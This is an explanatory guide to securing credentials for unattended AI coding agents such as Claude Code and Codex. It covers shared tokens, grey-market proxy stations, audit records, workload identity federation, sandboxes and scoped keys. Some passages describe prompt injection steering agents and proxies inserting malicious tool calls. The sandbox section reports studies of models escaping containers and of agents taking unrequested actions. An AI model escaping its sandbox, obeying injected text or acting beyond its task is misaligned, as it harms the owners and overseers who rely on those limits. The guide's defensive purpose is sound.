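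A permitted job can lose access too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, lets Anthropic slow, limit, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation. The policy mainly covers harmful uses, but prompt injection could make even an agent that repairs tests request something harmful. If this happens to Ana's agent at 3 a.m., the request comes from her account, and nobody is there to see a warning or stop the next attempt.

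A change in billing may be harder to notice than a suspension, because the job can keep running. After April 4, an OpenClaw job on a Claude plan would have stopped if extra usage was off. If the owner had already turned extra usage on for another purpose, the job could have continued at a much higher price. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* found that the assistant now cost $25 to $50 a day. Over 30 days that comes to $750 to $1,500, compared with $100 or $200 for a Max plan.

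More changes are likely while providers sell automated work at a loss. Megalaa and colleagues note that Anthropic has repeatedly announced cuts to its plans and then withdrawn them after complaints. OpenClaw warns its users that Anthropic can change billing and limits without a new OpenClaw release. The rules an owner read when setting up a server in January could have been out of date by April.

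Ana can prepare by setting up an alert for nights when the job doesn't finish and keeping a second way to run it. If that is an API key, she should store it away from the server until she needs it. Otherwise a thief could find it there, and Claude Code would use it instead of her subscription. A key from the same company helps only with some kinds of cutoff. It would have kept an OpenClaw job running after April 4, at API prices, but Anthropic's Usage Policy also applies to API customers. If missing two weeks of runs would cause real harm, Ana needs a backup with a different provider, and she should test it in advance.

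## What goes wrong when people or machines share an account?

Suppose Ana now shares her server with two colleagues, Ben and Chloe. All three log in as the same Linux user, `dev`, and run jobs with a one-year Claude Code token from Ana's $100-a-month plan. Anthropic priced that plan for one person, but this arrangement would cause trouble even if the plan covered all three.

### A team on one token

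At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, a job changes the company's code and breaks its checkout page. Anthropic's records show Ana's account, and the server's log shows the shared Linux account, `dev`. Neither record shows whether Ben or Chloe started the job, or whether the agent followed instructions a stranger had hidden in a bug report. With a separate Linux account for each person, the server's log could show who started the job, but Anthropic's records would still show Ana's account.

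As of May 2026, OpenAI lists shared identities among the main risks of its Codex access tokens. It warns that reusing one person's token across unrelated teams "makes ownership and audit trails harder to interpret", and tells customers to create each token for a specific workflow owner.

The three colleagues also share one allowance. If Ben uses 80% of the week's allowance on Monday by having the agent rewrite an old part of the code, Chloe's jobs might use up the rest by Wednesday, and Ana's nightly security updates would then stop until the limit resets. Sharing also makes theft harder to notice. De Swardt noticed something was wrong when his usage rose while he wasn't working, but Ana, Ben and Chloe would each assume that one of the others was busy.

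They can also read one another's work, because Claude Code saves its session history in a configuration directory that all three share. As of November 2026, users can set `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` to give each account its own directory, but the history still isn't private on Ana's server because anyone working as `dev` can open every directory that belongs to `dev`.

The one-year token only lets Ben and Chloe send model requests. Ana's ordinary login might also have given them access to her connected services, such as her email. With her password, they could have read her saved chats in a browser.

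Then Ben leaves the company. Ana deletes his SSH key so he can't log in to the server, but he may have copied the token. To shut him out, she has to create a new token, install it everywhere the team used the old one, and then revoke the old one. With four servers and two CI runners, that means six changes, and any job she forgets will stop. A busy team may put off the work, and Ben's copy could then keep working for months. If each person had a separate token, she could revoke Ben's without touching the others.

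If the token came from Ben's personal plan, no company administrator can cancel it, and jobs that use it stop when he ends his subscription. In a ChatGPT workspace, an administrator should revoke a departing colleague's Codex tokens separately, because OpenAI's token instructions do not say whether removing the person from the workspace also cancels them.

### Machines and agents that share an identity

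Sharing a token between machines causes similar problems even if one person owns them all. Suppose Ana copies one Claude Code token to five servers and later sees usage she can't explain. She doesn't know which server leaked the token, so she has to inspect all five. If each server had its own token, she could revoke them one at a time and see which revocation stopped the unexplained usage. Machines that share a Codex login can also lock each other out when they refresh it.

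An agent often shares its owner's identity too. If Ana's agent deletes a repository with her GitHub token, GitHub records the deletion as Ana's. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", whether between people or with agents. It says an agent with a local user's account can impersonate that user, which makes it harder to prove who carried out an action.

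Sharing credentials is common. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* (November 2026) cites a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, an API software company. A quarter of the organizations already ran agents that called their live APIs. Roughly 30% had such agents share credentials with other programs, and roughly 40% had not yet decided how to handle agents' credentials.

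### How transfer stations pool accounts

Some businesses, including the transfer stations mentioned earlier, share accounts on purpose. The stations combine many accounts behind one internet address and sell access to them. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. Many of the customers are in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models, but Qian found that low prices also attract them.

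A customer pays the station, receives a key that the station has issued, and changes a setting so that the coding agent sends its requests there instead of to Anthropic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains what a router of this kind does with each request:

1. It checks the customer's key.
2. It picks an account from its pool and attaches that account's credential.
3. It forwards the request to the provider.
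4. It passes the answer back and records the usage.

The provider sees an ordinary request from the account the station picked. Customers never see that account or its credential, so a station can replace a suspended account without customers having to change anything.

The accounts come from several sources. Unit 42 says many operators use stolen credentials, because buying access at full price and reselling it at a discount would lose money. Qian describes operators who register accounts in bulk to collect a $5 free credit, buy other people's unused allowance, or exploit corporate and educational discounts. Other accounts come from people who paid with stolen cards. Qian could not establish what share of the accounts involves stolen cards, and Unit 42 gives no figure for stolen credentials, so some stations may rely mostly on abusing discounts and free credit.

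Qian reports that station operators also divide $200 Claude plans among customers. In a hypothetical case, an operator splits one plan among ten customers, charges each $30 a month, and limits each customer's hourly use. The operator takes in $300 and keeps $100, while each customer gets usage that could cost much more at API prices.

According to Qian, stations usually charge one yuan for usage that costs a dollar at official prices, a discount of about 86% at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. Okta examined an English-language service called Poison Claude, which advertised prices of 5% to 15% of the official rate. Its operators said they bought accounts with bonus credit and added them to a pool. Another service, Ecomagent, attributed its prices to credits that AI companies give to startups.

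Both services were small. Poison Claude had 881 users in total, according to a count it exposed through a configuration mistake, and Ecomagent had fewer than 1,000. Chinese-language services appear to be much larger. Unit 42 says that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of requests a day, but does not explain how it got that figure. Qian cites an Anthropic report of one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

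If a station adds Ana's stolen token to its pool, its customers' requests all look like hers. Qian notes that the provider sees the proxy's internet address, not the real user's, so blocking one suspicious address might stop many customers without identifying any of them.

### What the operator can read and change

The station can read the customer's code even though the connection is encrypted. The encryption from the customer's machine ends at the station, which decrypts the request to check the key and choose an account, then opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. While handling the request, the station holds the full text of the prompt, the answer, and everything that passes to or from the agent's tools.

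A coding agent sends a lot of private material this way. To fix a test, it may send the model several files and the output of commands it has run. If one of those files contains a database password, the station's operator can read that too.

Operators have a reason to keep this data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access mainly serves to attract customers, and that the real profit comes from the customers' logs, which others can use to train models. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes free relays that exist mainly to collect data. Qian could not verify whether operators systematically sell the logs, or to whom. Customers cannot check either, because a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*).

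The operator can also change the model's answers before they reach the agent. These answers can include "tool calls", which are instructions for the agent to act, such as by running a command. If the operator adds a command, an agent that works without approval prompts may run it on the customer's server. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them.

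Wu and colleagues found no confirmed case of inserted malicious content in 3,332 responses from 20 relays. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues sent harmless, separate requests, which could have missed attacks that begin only when a credential appears or a session runs for a long time. They also excluded services that required cryptocurrency or had no English interface. But in the first round of tests, four of the relays returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them.

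Customers may not get the model they paid for, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services and tested three of them. (Qian's article and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* both say it audited all 17.) On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the three services. The researchers also tested the model's identity on 24 connections, and 11 failed.

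A higher price offers some reassurance but no guarantee. In Wu and colleagues' first round, answers from seven of ten cheap relays differed noticeably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten relays that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the gap could be due to chance. Five relays also reported more input than the official service did for identical requests, and the researchers confirmed that one of them charged the customer for the extra input.

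Legitimate services such as OpenRouter also pass requests to several providers, and their software can read those requests, but they document where requests go and have agreements with the providers. Of the 17 services Zhang and colleagues studied, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper. A customer whose code leaked from one of these services might have nobody to contact.

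### Giving each token an owner

A company can avoid much of the confusion on Ana's server by recording every token when someone creates it. The record needs the token's purpose, its owner, the machines that hold it and its expiry date, but not the token itself. An entry might read "`nightly-tests`; Chloe; repairs failing tests; build server; expires January 31." When Chloe leaves, a colleague can search the records for her name, create a replacement token for the job, and revoke hers.

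Companies often do not know which agents they have. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, of whom 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high. Yet 82% had discovered an agent in the past year that their security, IT or governance staff did not know about. Token Security, which paid for the survey, sells tools for finding and governing agents, so it benefits from alarming results. Still, the two answers suggest that a list of agents is more reliable than staff's confidence that they know about them all.

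Limiting who may create tokens makes the list easier to keep. In a ChatGPT workspace (as of May 2026), permission to use Codex does not automatically include permission to create access tokens, and an administrator can limit token creation to certain groups. Administrators see every token and its creator, while other members who can create tokens see only their own. But even administrators can create tokens only under their own identity, so each automated job still appears under its token creator's name.

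Anthropic offers a similar choice for companies that pay by usage. People with the "Claude Code" role in its developer console can create only Claude Code keys, while those with the "Developer" role can create any kind of key.

### Keeping logins inside the company

A company may also want to stop staff from using personal accounts on its machines. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI requires its own employees to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT and accepts only its enterprise workspace, so their activity appears in its compliance logs.

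As of November 2026, administrators can restrict Claude Code logins with two settings. `forceLoginMethod` sets how people sign in, and `forceLoginOrgUUID` names the organization their claude.ai account must belong to. Claude Code rejects logins from any organization not named in the setting, and exits at startup if the claude.ai credential in use belongs to one.

`claude setup-token` and `/install-github-app`, which sets up Claude Code for use with GitHub, enforce the login method but not the organization. This is the gap mentioned earlier.

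Suppose Ben's employer has configured both settings on his work laptop. He runs `claude setup-token` while his browser is still signed in to his personal Claude account, and he clicks to approve. This gives him a one-year token on his own plan, which he puts on a company server for a nightly job. He may not have meant to evade anything, but the company's code now passes through an account that the company does not control, and its administrators cannot revoke the token.

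The startup check might catch this token if the server has the same settings as the laptop. Anthropic does not say specifically whether the check covers a one-year token in an environment variable, so an administrator should test it. A rented server that someone set up on their own probably lacks those settings, so nothing on the server would enforce the restriction.

The restriction also works differently for other credentials:

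- Claude Code refuses to start with an API key from an environment variable, because it cannot check which organization the key belongs to.
- For a sign-in through Anthropic's developer console, it can suggest the company's organization but does not check which one the person used.
- It does not check the organization for sessions through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, where the cloud provider's own access rules apply.

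Administrators need to install the settings through the company's device management software. Settings sent from Anthropic's servers arrive only after a person signs in to the company's organization, so they cannot control the first login. Another setting, `allowedProviders`, limits the services through which a managed machine may reach Claude. A company could use it to stop staff from connecting Claude Code to a transfer station.

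### What the audit records show

An audit record can help a company find out what an agent did only if the job signs in with a type of account the record covers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that let companies with a Claude Enterprise plan retrieve records of Claude Code sessions. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (as of November 2026), a record includes the user's identity, times, prompts, Claude's answers, and the text of tool calls and their results.

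| How the job signs in | Session content in the company's compliance records? | How long the provider keeps it there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise account | Yes | Six years by default |
| Personal Claude plan | No | Not applicable |
| Anthropic API key | No | Not applicable |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or another cloud provider | No | Not applicable |
| Codex through a company's ChatGPT workspace | Yes | Up to 30 days |
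| OpenAI API key | No | Not applicable |

Gaps in activity records matter for servers, where API keys are common. Anthropic's *Claude Platform Compliance API* says API customers can get records of logins and account changes, but not of what people or programs asked the model. Recording begins only when the customer turns it on, so an administrator who turns it on after a theft cannot recover records of earlier events.

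Even with an Enterprise account, the record covers only the conversation with Claude, because Anthropic builds it from the requests that reach its own computers. If a malicious start-up hook copies Ana's credential files on the server without contacting the model, the record doesn't show the theft. It also leaves out the machine's details and the agent's working folder. If Ben and Chloe both use Ana's token, their sessions appear under her name, and her manager has to guess from the prompts who started each one.

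Anthropic says it captures sessions while users are signed in with their Enterprise account, but not whether this includes jobs that use a one-year token. An administrator can check by running a short job and looking for it in the records a few minutes later.

A company that needs details about the machine can have Claude Code export logs through OpenTelemetry, a standard for such data. These logs can include the folder and the type of terminal. The company has to run its own system to collect them, and someone who controls the server could probably turn the logging off.

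OpenAI's *Governance* describes similar records for Codex. They show who ran a task, when it ran and which model it used, and who created or revoked an access token. The token records would help a company find a token that a thief had created with an employee's account. But OpenAI keeps these records for at most 30 days. If someone discovers a theft six weeks after it began, the records of its first days will be gone unless the company exported them.

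The exported records also need protection. Anthropic does not remove passwords or other credentials from the transcripts it provides. If an agent printed a database password during a session, the password could stay in the record for six years. Anyone who can read the records could use the password until the company changes it.

### Official guidance on agent identity

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys when an organization leaves them unchanged, shares them between agents or protects them poorly. In one example, an attacker takes control of a tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

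According to *Joint agency AI guidance*, a summary on a personal website, the agencies want organizations to keep a list of authorized agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. This goes further than a spreadsheet of token owners, because the service itself would reject an unlisted key. The agencies also prefer short-lived credentials to lasting ones, and neither Anthropic's one-year token nor an ordinary API key is short-lived.

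NIST is working on more detailed advice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to help access systems tell agents from people and link each agent's actions to its own identity and to a responsible user. On Ana's server, the record would show that an agent working for Chloe changed the checkout page. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines to help organizations protect access tokens from attackers.

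Small teams will get less help from this work at first. NIST's project focuses on companies that control both their agents and the systems those agents use, and may cover agents run by individuals later. Methods for giving a consumer's agent its own credential, tied to the person it works for, are still at an early stage. According to NIST's August post, people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one. For Ana's team, copying one token to every machine is still the easiest option.

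## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

A safeguard can reduce the number of long-lived secrets on a server, keep secrets where the agent cannot read them, tie a token to one machine, or limit the harm a credential can do. Each stops different attacks, so most owners need more than one. Safeguards also cost money, take time to set up, or make work less convenient.

### Exchanging the server's identity for a short-lived token

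With workload identity federation, a server proves its identity and receives a short-lived token, so it does not have to store a long-lived secret. Large cloud companies already give rented machines an identity. A program on the machine can request an identity token, a signed statement such as "this is Ana's test server", and other companies can check the signature. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced in June that federation was generally available and covered Claude Code.

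Suppose Ana rents a server from Google Cloud. According to Anthropic, she first sets up three things in the Claude Console:

- an issuer, the organization whose signatures Anthropic should accept, in this case Google;
- a service account, an identity for a machine, with no password or email address;
- a rule that sets which identity tokens may use the service account and how long the resulting access tokens last.

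The nightly job then works like this:

1. The server gets an identity token from Google.
2. Claude Code sends it to Anthropic and names Ana's rule.
3. Anthropic checks Google's signature and compares the token's contents with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token. It lasts an hour by default, and Ana can choose any period from one minute to 24 hours.
5. Claude Code sends the access token with its model requests, and the server repeats the exchange before the token expires.

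This protects Ana best against thieves who copy files and use or sell them later. If nobody revokes the token, a thief who copies a one-year token at a random time can use it for six months on average, compared with half an hour for a one-hour token.

Federation does much less against an intruder who is still on the server, because the intruder can keep requesting new identity tokens. The access token is still a bearer token, and by default it grants as much access as an API key for the same workspace. Anthropic warns that federation is only as secure as the organization that signs the identity tokens.

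Ana also has to write the rule carefully. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* explains that GitHub's identity tokens name the repository and the event that started the job. So Ana can accept jobs from her main branch and refuse those from pull requests. But a job that starts when someone opens an issue normally runs on the main branch, so the rule would accept it even if the issue contained hidden instructions.

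The main cost of federation is that Ana loses the flat subscription price, because it uses a developer account billed by usage. Her server also needs an identity. A Google Cloud server can get one without extra configuration at Google, according to Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud*, but a $6 server from a small hosting company may not have one. An owner can instead run a separate identity service, as authentik's *Integrate with Anthropic Workload Identity Federation* describes. The server must still prove its identity to that service, and if it uses a stored password, it again holds a long-lived secret.

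OpenAI offers federation for its API and, in beta, for Codex. The Codex version requires a managed ChatGPT workspace, and OpenAI has to enable it. Each rule gives access to one workspace as one user or service account, and the resulting tokens last at most an hour. The exchange returns no refresh token, so an attacker can't steal one. On AWS servers, the owner writes Amazon's identity token to a file that Codex reads, according to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS*.

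Claude Code uses an API key or a one-year token before it tries federation, so an old credential can cancel the benefit of federation without any visible sign. Claude Code also ignores federation in bare mode, so an owner cannot combine federation with bare mode's protection against a project's hooks.

### Do short-lived tokens break overnight jobs?

A run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., like Kai Zhou's at Nuro, would need about eight one-hour tokens. The server can repeat the exchange without a person. Anthropic's software libraries try to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If Anthropic's token service does not respond, they keep using the old token, but they report an error if they have no new one 30 seconds before it expires. An outage of about 90 seconds when a token is due for renewal could therefore interrupt a job.

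Ana can choose longer-lived tokens to renew them less often, but Anthropic limits an access token's lifetime to twice the time left on the identity token. If Google's identity token has an hour left, the access token lasts at most two hours, even if Ana's rule allows 24.

A stale identity token is a more likely cause of failure. Suppose Ana's script saves a one-hour identity token to a file at 10 p.m. and never updates it. The renewal at 10:58 succeeds, but the identity token has only two minutes left, so the new access token lasts only four minutes. The next renewal fails, and the job stops just after 11 p.m. A timer that writes a new identity token to the file every half hour prevents this, because the libraries reread the file at each exchange.

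Long-lived credentials also interrupt jobs when they expire. A one-year token stops working on a date Ana has probably forgotten, and an ordinary login can expire too. Interruptions are a strong objection to tokens that a person must replace every week, but a much weaker one to tokens that the server renews. Anthropic describes this renewal schedule for its libraries, so Ana should still test Claude Code itself with a run of more than an hour before she relies on it.

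### Fetching keys from a vault

A vault is a service that stores secrets and gives them only to approved programs. Claude Code can fetch an API key from one through a key-helper script, which the owner names in the setting `apiKeyHelper`. The key then doesn't have to be in a startup file, where malware or an old backup could expose it. If five servers use the same vault entry, the owner only has to replace the key once. Unlike federation, a key-helper script also works in bare mode.

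The script does not hide the key from the agent. Both normally run under the same user account, so an agent that follows injected instructions can run the script and read the key. The server also needs a way to log in to the vault, which may be another long-lived secret. If the vault is down, the job fails. Anthropic says requests stop within three attempts when the script returns an error or prints nothing.

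A vault can return short-lived keys, but if it returns the same permanent key each time, a stolen copy keeps working. OpenAI recommends setting an expiry date on Codex access tokens. This limits how long a stolen copy works, but someone has to replace each token before it expires.

### Keeping secrets where the agent cannot read them

The easiest barrier to set up is a separate Linux user account for the agent. Ana can create an account called `agent`, run the nightly job there, and keep her SSH keys and scripts in her own account with permissions that exclude other users. A malicious package that runs as `agent` then cannot open them, as long as `agent` has no administrator rights. Setup takes a few minutes, and sharing files between the two accounts takes some extra work. The separate account does not protect the model credential, because `agent` needs it to do its work.

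A disposable container isolates the agent more. Programs in it have their own view of files, processes and the network, but they share the server's kernel, the core of the operating system. Ana's script can create a new container each night, copy the repository into it, and delete it when the job ends. Malware that adds a start-up hook to the container's home directory disappears with the container. Any secret Ana passes in is still exposed, and harmful changes survive if she keeps the agent's code. She also has to maintain a container image with the right tools.

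Claude Code's built-in sandbox is easier to set up but covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools, its MCP servers and the project's hooks run outside it, so Anthropic does not consider the sandbox sufficient on its own for fully unattended runs. Commands inside the sandbox can also read most files on the machine unless the owner blocks directories such as the home directory.

If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic. This can easily happen on a newly rented server running Ubuntu 24.04 or later, which blocks a feature the sandbox needs until the owner changes a security setting. If nobody reads the warning, the job could run without the sandbox for months. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code stop instead.

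### A proxy that adds the credential

A proxy outside the container can keep even the model credential away from the agent. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this arrangement in Docker Sandboxes, a free product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine:

1. The agent sends a request with a meaningless placeholder where the credential belongs.
2. The proxy looks up the real credential for that destination.
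3. It replaces the placeholder and forwards the request.
4. It passes the answer back to the agent.

Someone who copies every file and environment variable in the sandbox gets only the placeholder, which is useless on another machine. Codexui-android, the package that copied Codex logins, would have had no login to copy in such a sandbox.

The proxy does not prevent misuse while the agent is running, because it adds the credential to any permitted request the agent sends. If text in a bug report leads the agent to request the deletion of a GitHub branch, the proxy adds Ana's token and GitHub deletes the branch, even though the attacker never sees the token. Malware in the sandbox could use up Ana's model allowance in the same way until the sandbox stops.

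Ana can reduce this misuse by having the proxy refuse some requests. Cloudflare gives an example rule that allows read requests, and logs and blocks all others. This would stop the deletion, but the agent can still send text out in the address of a read request. The rule also cannot apply to requests to the model, because the agent has to send it text.

How much setup the proxy needs depends on the service. For model requests, Anthropic lets the owner point Claude Code at the proxy with one setting. Connections to GitHub and most other services are encrypted end to end, so the proxy has to decrypt them. The owner must install the proxy's certificate in the container and deal with programs that ignore proxy settings. The proxy holds all the real credentials, so an intruder who takes over the host can still read them. On a Linux server without a keyring, Docker stores them in a file protected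 only by its permissions.

### How well do sandboxes hold?

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured whether models can break out of containers. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built 18 test environments, each with a known weakness. They told the models to escape but didn't tell them what the weakness was. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped in about half of their runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%. Many attempts cost about $1.

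At first, no model solved any task in the two hardest groups. In tests a few months later, newer models had a usage limit 40 times as large, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once from every environment. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox had crashed.

Every test contained a deliberate weakness, so these results do not show that models can escape from a patched and carefully configured container. But the easiest tasks used mistakes that people make in practice, such as giving a container control of Docker itself. Models also found four unintended escape routes, some of which used default login details on the surrounding test machine. Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on plain Docker isolation.

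A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends virtual machines as the minimum, with containers inside them. The computing overhead can be small. Anthropic says Firecracker, a program for running lightweight virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Setting up the network and the proxy takes far more effort.

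Lists of forbidden commands are much weaker than either kind of barrier. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Attackers could get around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. A shell usually offers many ways to do the same thing, so forbidding the standard delete command does not prevent deletion.

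The agents themselves also have vulnerabilities, and participants in the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest demonstrated some in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required each attack to work during ordinary use and excluded attacks that needed the protections switched off. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the companies already knew about. An owner who isolates the agent but never updates it leaves such flaws unpatched.

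Isolation also does not keep an agent within its task. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs in which researchers looked for harmless but unrequested actions. Claude Code took such actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Ana can add this statement for free, but its effect depends on the model.

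The research does not show whether isolation or narrow permissions protect better for the same effort. Rashidi's review includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none of them tested both against the same attacks. Ana has good reason to use both, because a container limits what the agent can reach and narrow permissions limit what it can do there.

### Tokens that work on only one machine

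With DPoP, defined in the internet standard RFC 9449, the agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and the provider ties the token to the public key. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the request's address and the time. A thief who copies only the token cannot sign these proofs. But if the private key is in a file next to the token, the thief can copy both, so the key should be in a security chip that never releases it. An intruder on the server could still use the chip to sign proofs.

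Device-bound session credentials do something similar for browser sessions. This matters for the laptop Ana uses to manage her server, because infostealers copy browser sessions. Okta says Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, supports these credentials, but each website must also add support. Okta doesn't name any AI provider that has.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer DPoP for coding agents. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* states that when a server identifies itself with a certificate, the resulting token is not tied to the certificate and does not use DPoP. Codex does not support this kind of federation. Anthropic's federation guide describes ordinary bearer tokens.

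OpenAI's closest alternative is mutual TLS, in which the server must present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, a customer can require an accepted certificate for all API requests in a project. A stolen API key then fails unless the thief also has an accepted certificate and its private key. The key works with any accepted certificate, so one stolen from one of Ana's servers would work on another.

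Ana would have to issue certificates, replace them before they expire and send requests to a special address. OpenAI does not check lists of revoked certificates, so after a theft she may have to change which certificates the project accepts. xAI offers a similar check to enterprise customers on request, according to xAI's *mTLS Authentication*.

### Limiting what a credential can do

The following limits reduce the harm even if an attacker controls the agent or has copied a credential.

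| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound allowlist | Sending secrets to unfamiliar addresses | Leaks through approved sites | Owner maintains the list, and some installations fail |
| IP address restriction | Using a copied key from another network | Misuse from the server itself | Owner updates it when the address changes |
| Firm spending cap | Charges above the cap | Theft up to the cap, again each month | Owner's jobs also stop at the cap |
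| Read-only key | Changes and deletions | Copying private data | Job needs another way to publish its work |
| Single-repository key | Access to the owner's other code | Damage to that repository | Owner manages more keys |
| Human approval of deployments and deletions | An agent or thief acting alone | A person approving something harmful | Work waits for that person |

An outbound allowlist gives less protection if it includes large sites. Anthropic warns that allowing all of `github.com` can let secrets leak, because an attacker can have a repository there. Anthropic's built-in proxy also relies on the site name a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach a forbidden site by naming an approved one.

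IP restrictions suit a rented server better than a laptop, since the server usually keeps the same address. Okta says some API keys support these restrictions. They would stop someone who buys a stolen key and uses it from another network, but not an attacker who sends requests through Ana's server.

Ana can base her spending cap on her normal costs. Her nightly job costs about $240 a month at API prices, so a $300 cap leaves room for several expensive nights. The cap has to stop requests instead of only sending a warning, and the credential on the server must not have permission to change it.

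Human approval works best when it is limited to a few important actions. People tend to approve routine prompts without much thought, but Ana may read one proposed change carefully in the morning. GitHub or the hosting company has to enforce the approval, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. A mandatory delay before deletion, like the 48 hours Railway introduced, also helps when the owner is asleep.

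### A redesign of Ana's server

Ana's old server has a one-year Claude Code token in its shell profile and a GitHub token that can change all her repositories. It also holds her customer database's password and an SSH key for her backup server. Her nightly job only needs to repair tests in one repository, so she can redesign the server as follows:

1. She removes the database password and the backup key from the server and replaces both, in case someone has already copied them. This costs almost nothing and removes the greatest danger.

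2. She moves the job to a Google Cloud server. She gives the server's Google identity no permissions within Google Cloud, because otherwise an intruder could use it to reach her other resources there.

3. In the Claude Console, she sets up federation for that identity, with one-hour access tokens and a monthly spending limit of $300.

4. Each night, a script creates a new container, copies the repository into it and starts Claude Code under an account without administrator rights. The container can reach only Anthropic and the registry that supplies the project's packages. Outside the container, a timer updates the identity token every half hour in a file that the agent can read but not change.

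5. When the agent finishes, a second script outside the container applies its changes to a fresh copy of the code and opens a pull request. It does not run Git in the agent's copy, since the agent could have left a hook there that would run outside the container.

6. The second script uses a GitHub App, a separate identity for automated work, with access to that one repository. GitHub requires Ana's approval before anyone can merge the change.

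7. She deletes the old Claude Code token and any API key from every startup and settings file, then uses `/status` to check that Claude Code has switched to federation. Finally, she revokes the old credentials and tests that they fail.

| What an intruder could use | Old server | New server, from inside the container | New server, with control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Up to a year with a copied token | Up to an hour with a copied access token | As long as the intruder stays, up to the spending limit |
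| GitHub | All of Ana's repositories | The copy of one repository | Proposed changes to one repository |
| Customer records and backups | Full access | None | None |

The GitHub App still needs a private key, so one long-lived secret remains on the host. The agent cannot read the key unless it escapes from the container. Ana could reduce that risk by running the job in a virtual machine.

The model costs about $240 a month, plus the server. If Ana also keeps her $100 Claude plan for daily work, she may be able to use its monthly API credit, which would reduce the job's cost to about $140. Anthropic describes that credit as paying for work done with an API key, so she should first check that it also covers federation. Setup could easily take a day for someone new to these tools.

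### A cheaper version with only a subscription

Ana may prefer to keep the $6 server and pay only for her Claude plan. She cannot use federation with the plan, but Docker Sandboxes can keep her subscription login away from the agent. She signs in outside the sandbox, the proxy renews the login, and Claude Code receives only a placeholder. Docker supports this for Codex too, but not for third-party agents. If Ana signs in to one of those inside the sandbox, the real token stays there. She should also check that her server can run virtual machines, since some cheap ones cannot.

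If it can't, a one-year token on a dedicated server is a reasonable second choice. Ana creates a separate user for the agent and stores the token in a file only that user can read. She logs out of the wider Claude login, turns off extra usage, and every two months replaces the token and revokes the old one. The agent works in a disposable container with a copy of one repository, and a script running under another user account publishes the agent's changes.

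Prompt injection could still expose the token, because the agent needs it inside the container. But a thief could only use up Ana's plan allowance, and only until she revokes the token. These measures add nothing to her monthly bill, but they take some time to maintain.

A Codex login is harder to use in a disposable container, because the script has to save the refreshed `auth.json` before it deletes the container. OpenAI prefers API keys for jobs like Ana's, and if hers runs only occasionally, a key with a low spending cap may be worth paying for to save the time she would spend maintaining the login.

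Ana could also give up the server and use Claude Code's cloud sessions, which her subscription covers. Each session runs in a virtual machine managed by Anthropic, with a default list of permitted sites. A proxy keeps her GitHub token outside the machine and gives the session narrower access to the repository. Cloud sessions remove most of the setup work but don't suit jobs that need a database or other service on her private network.
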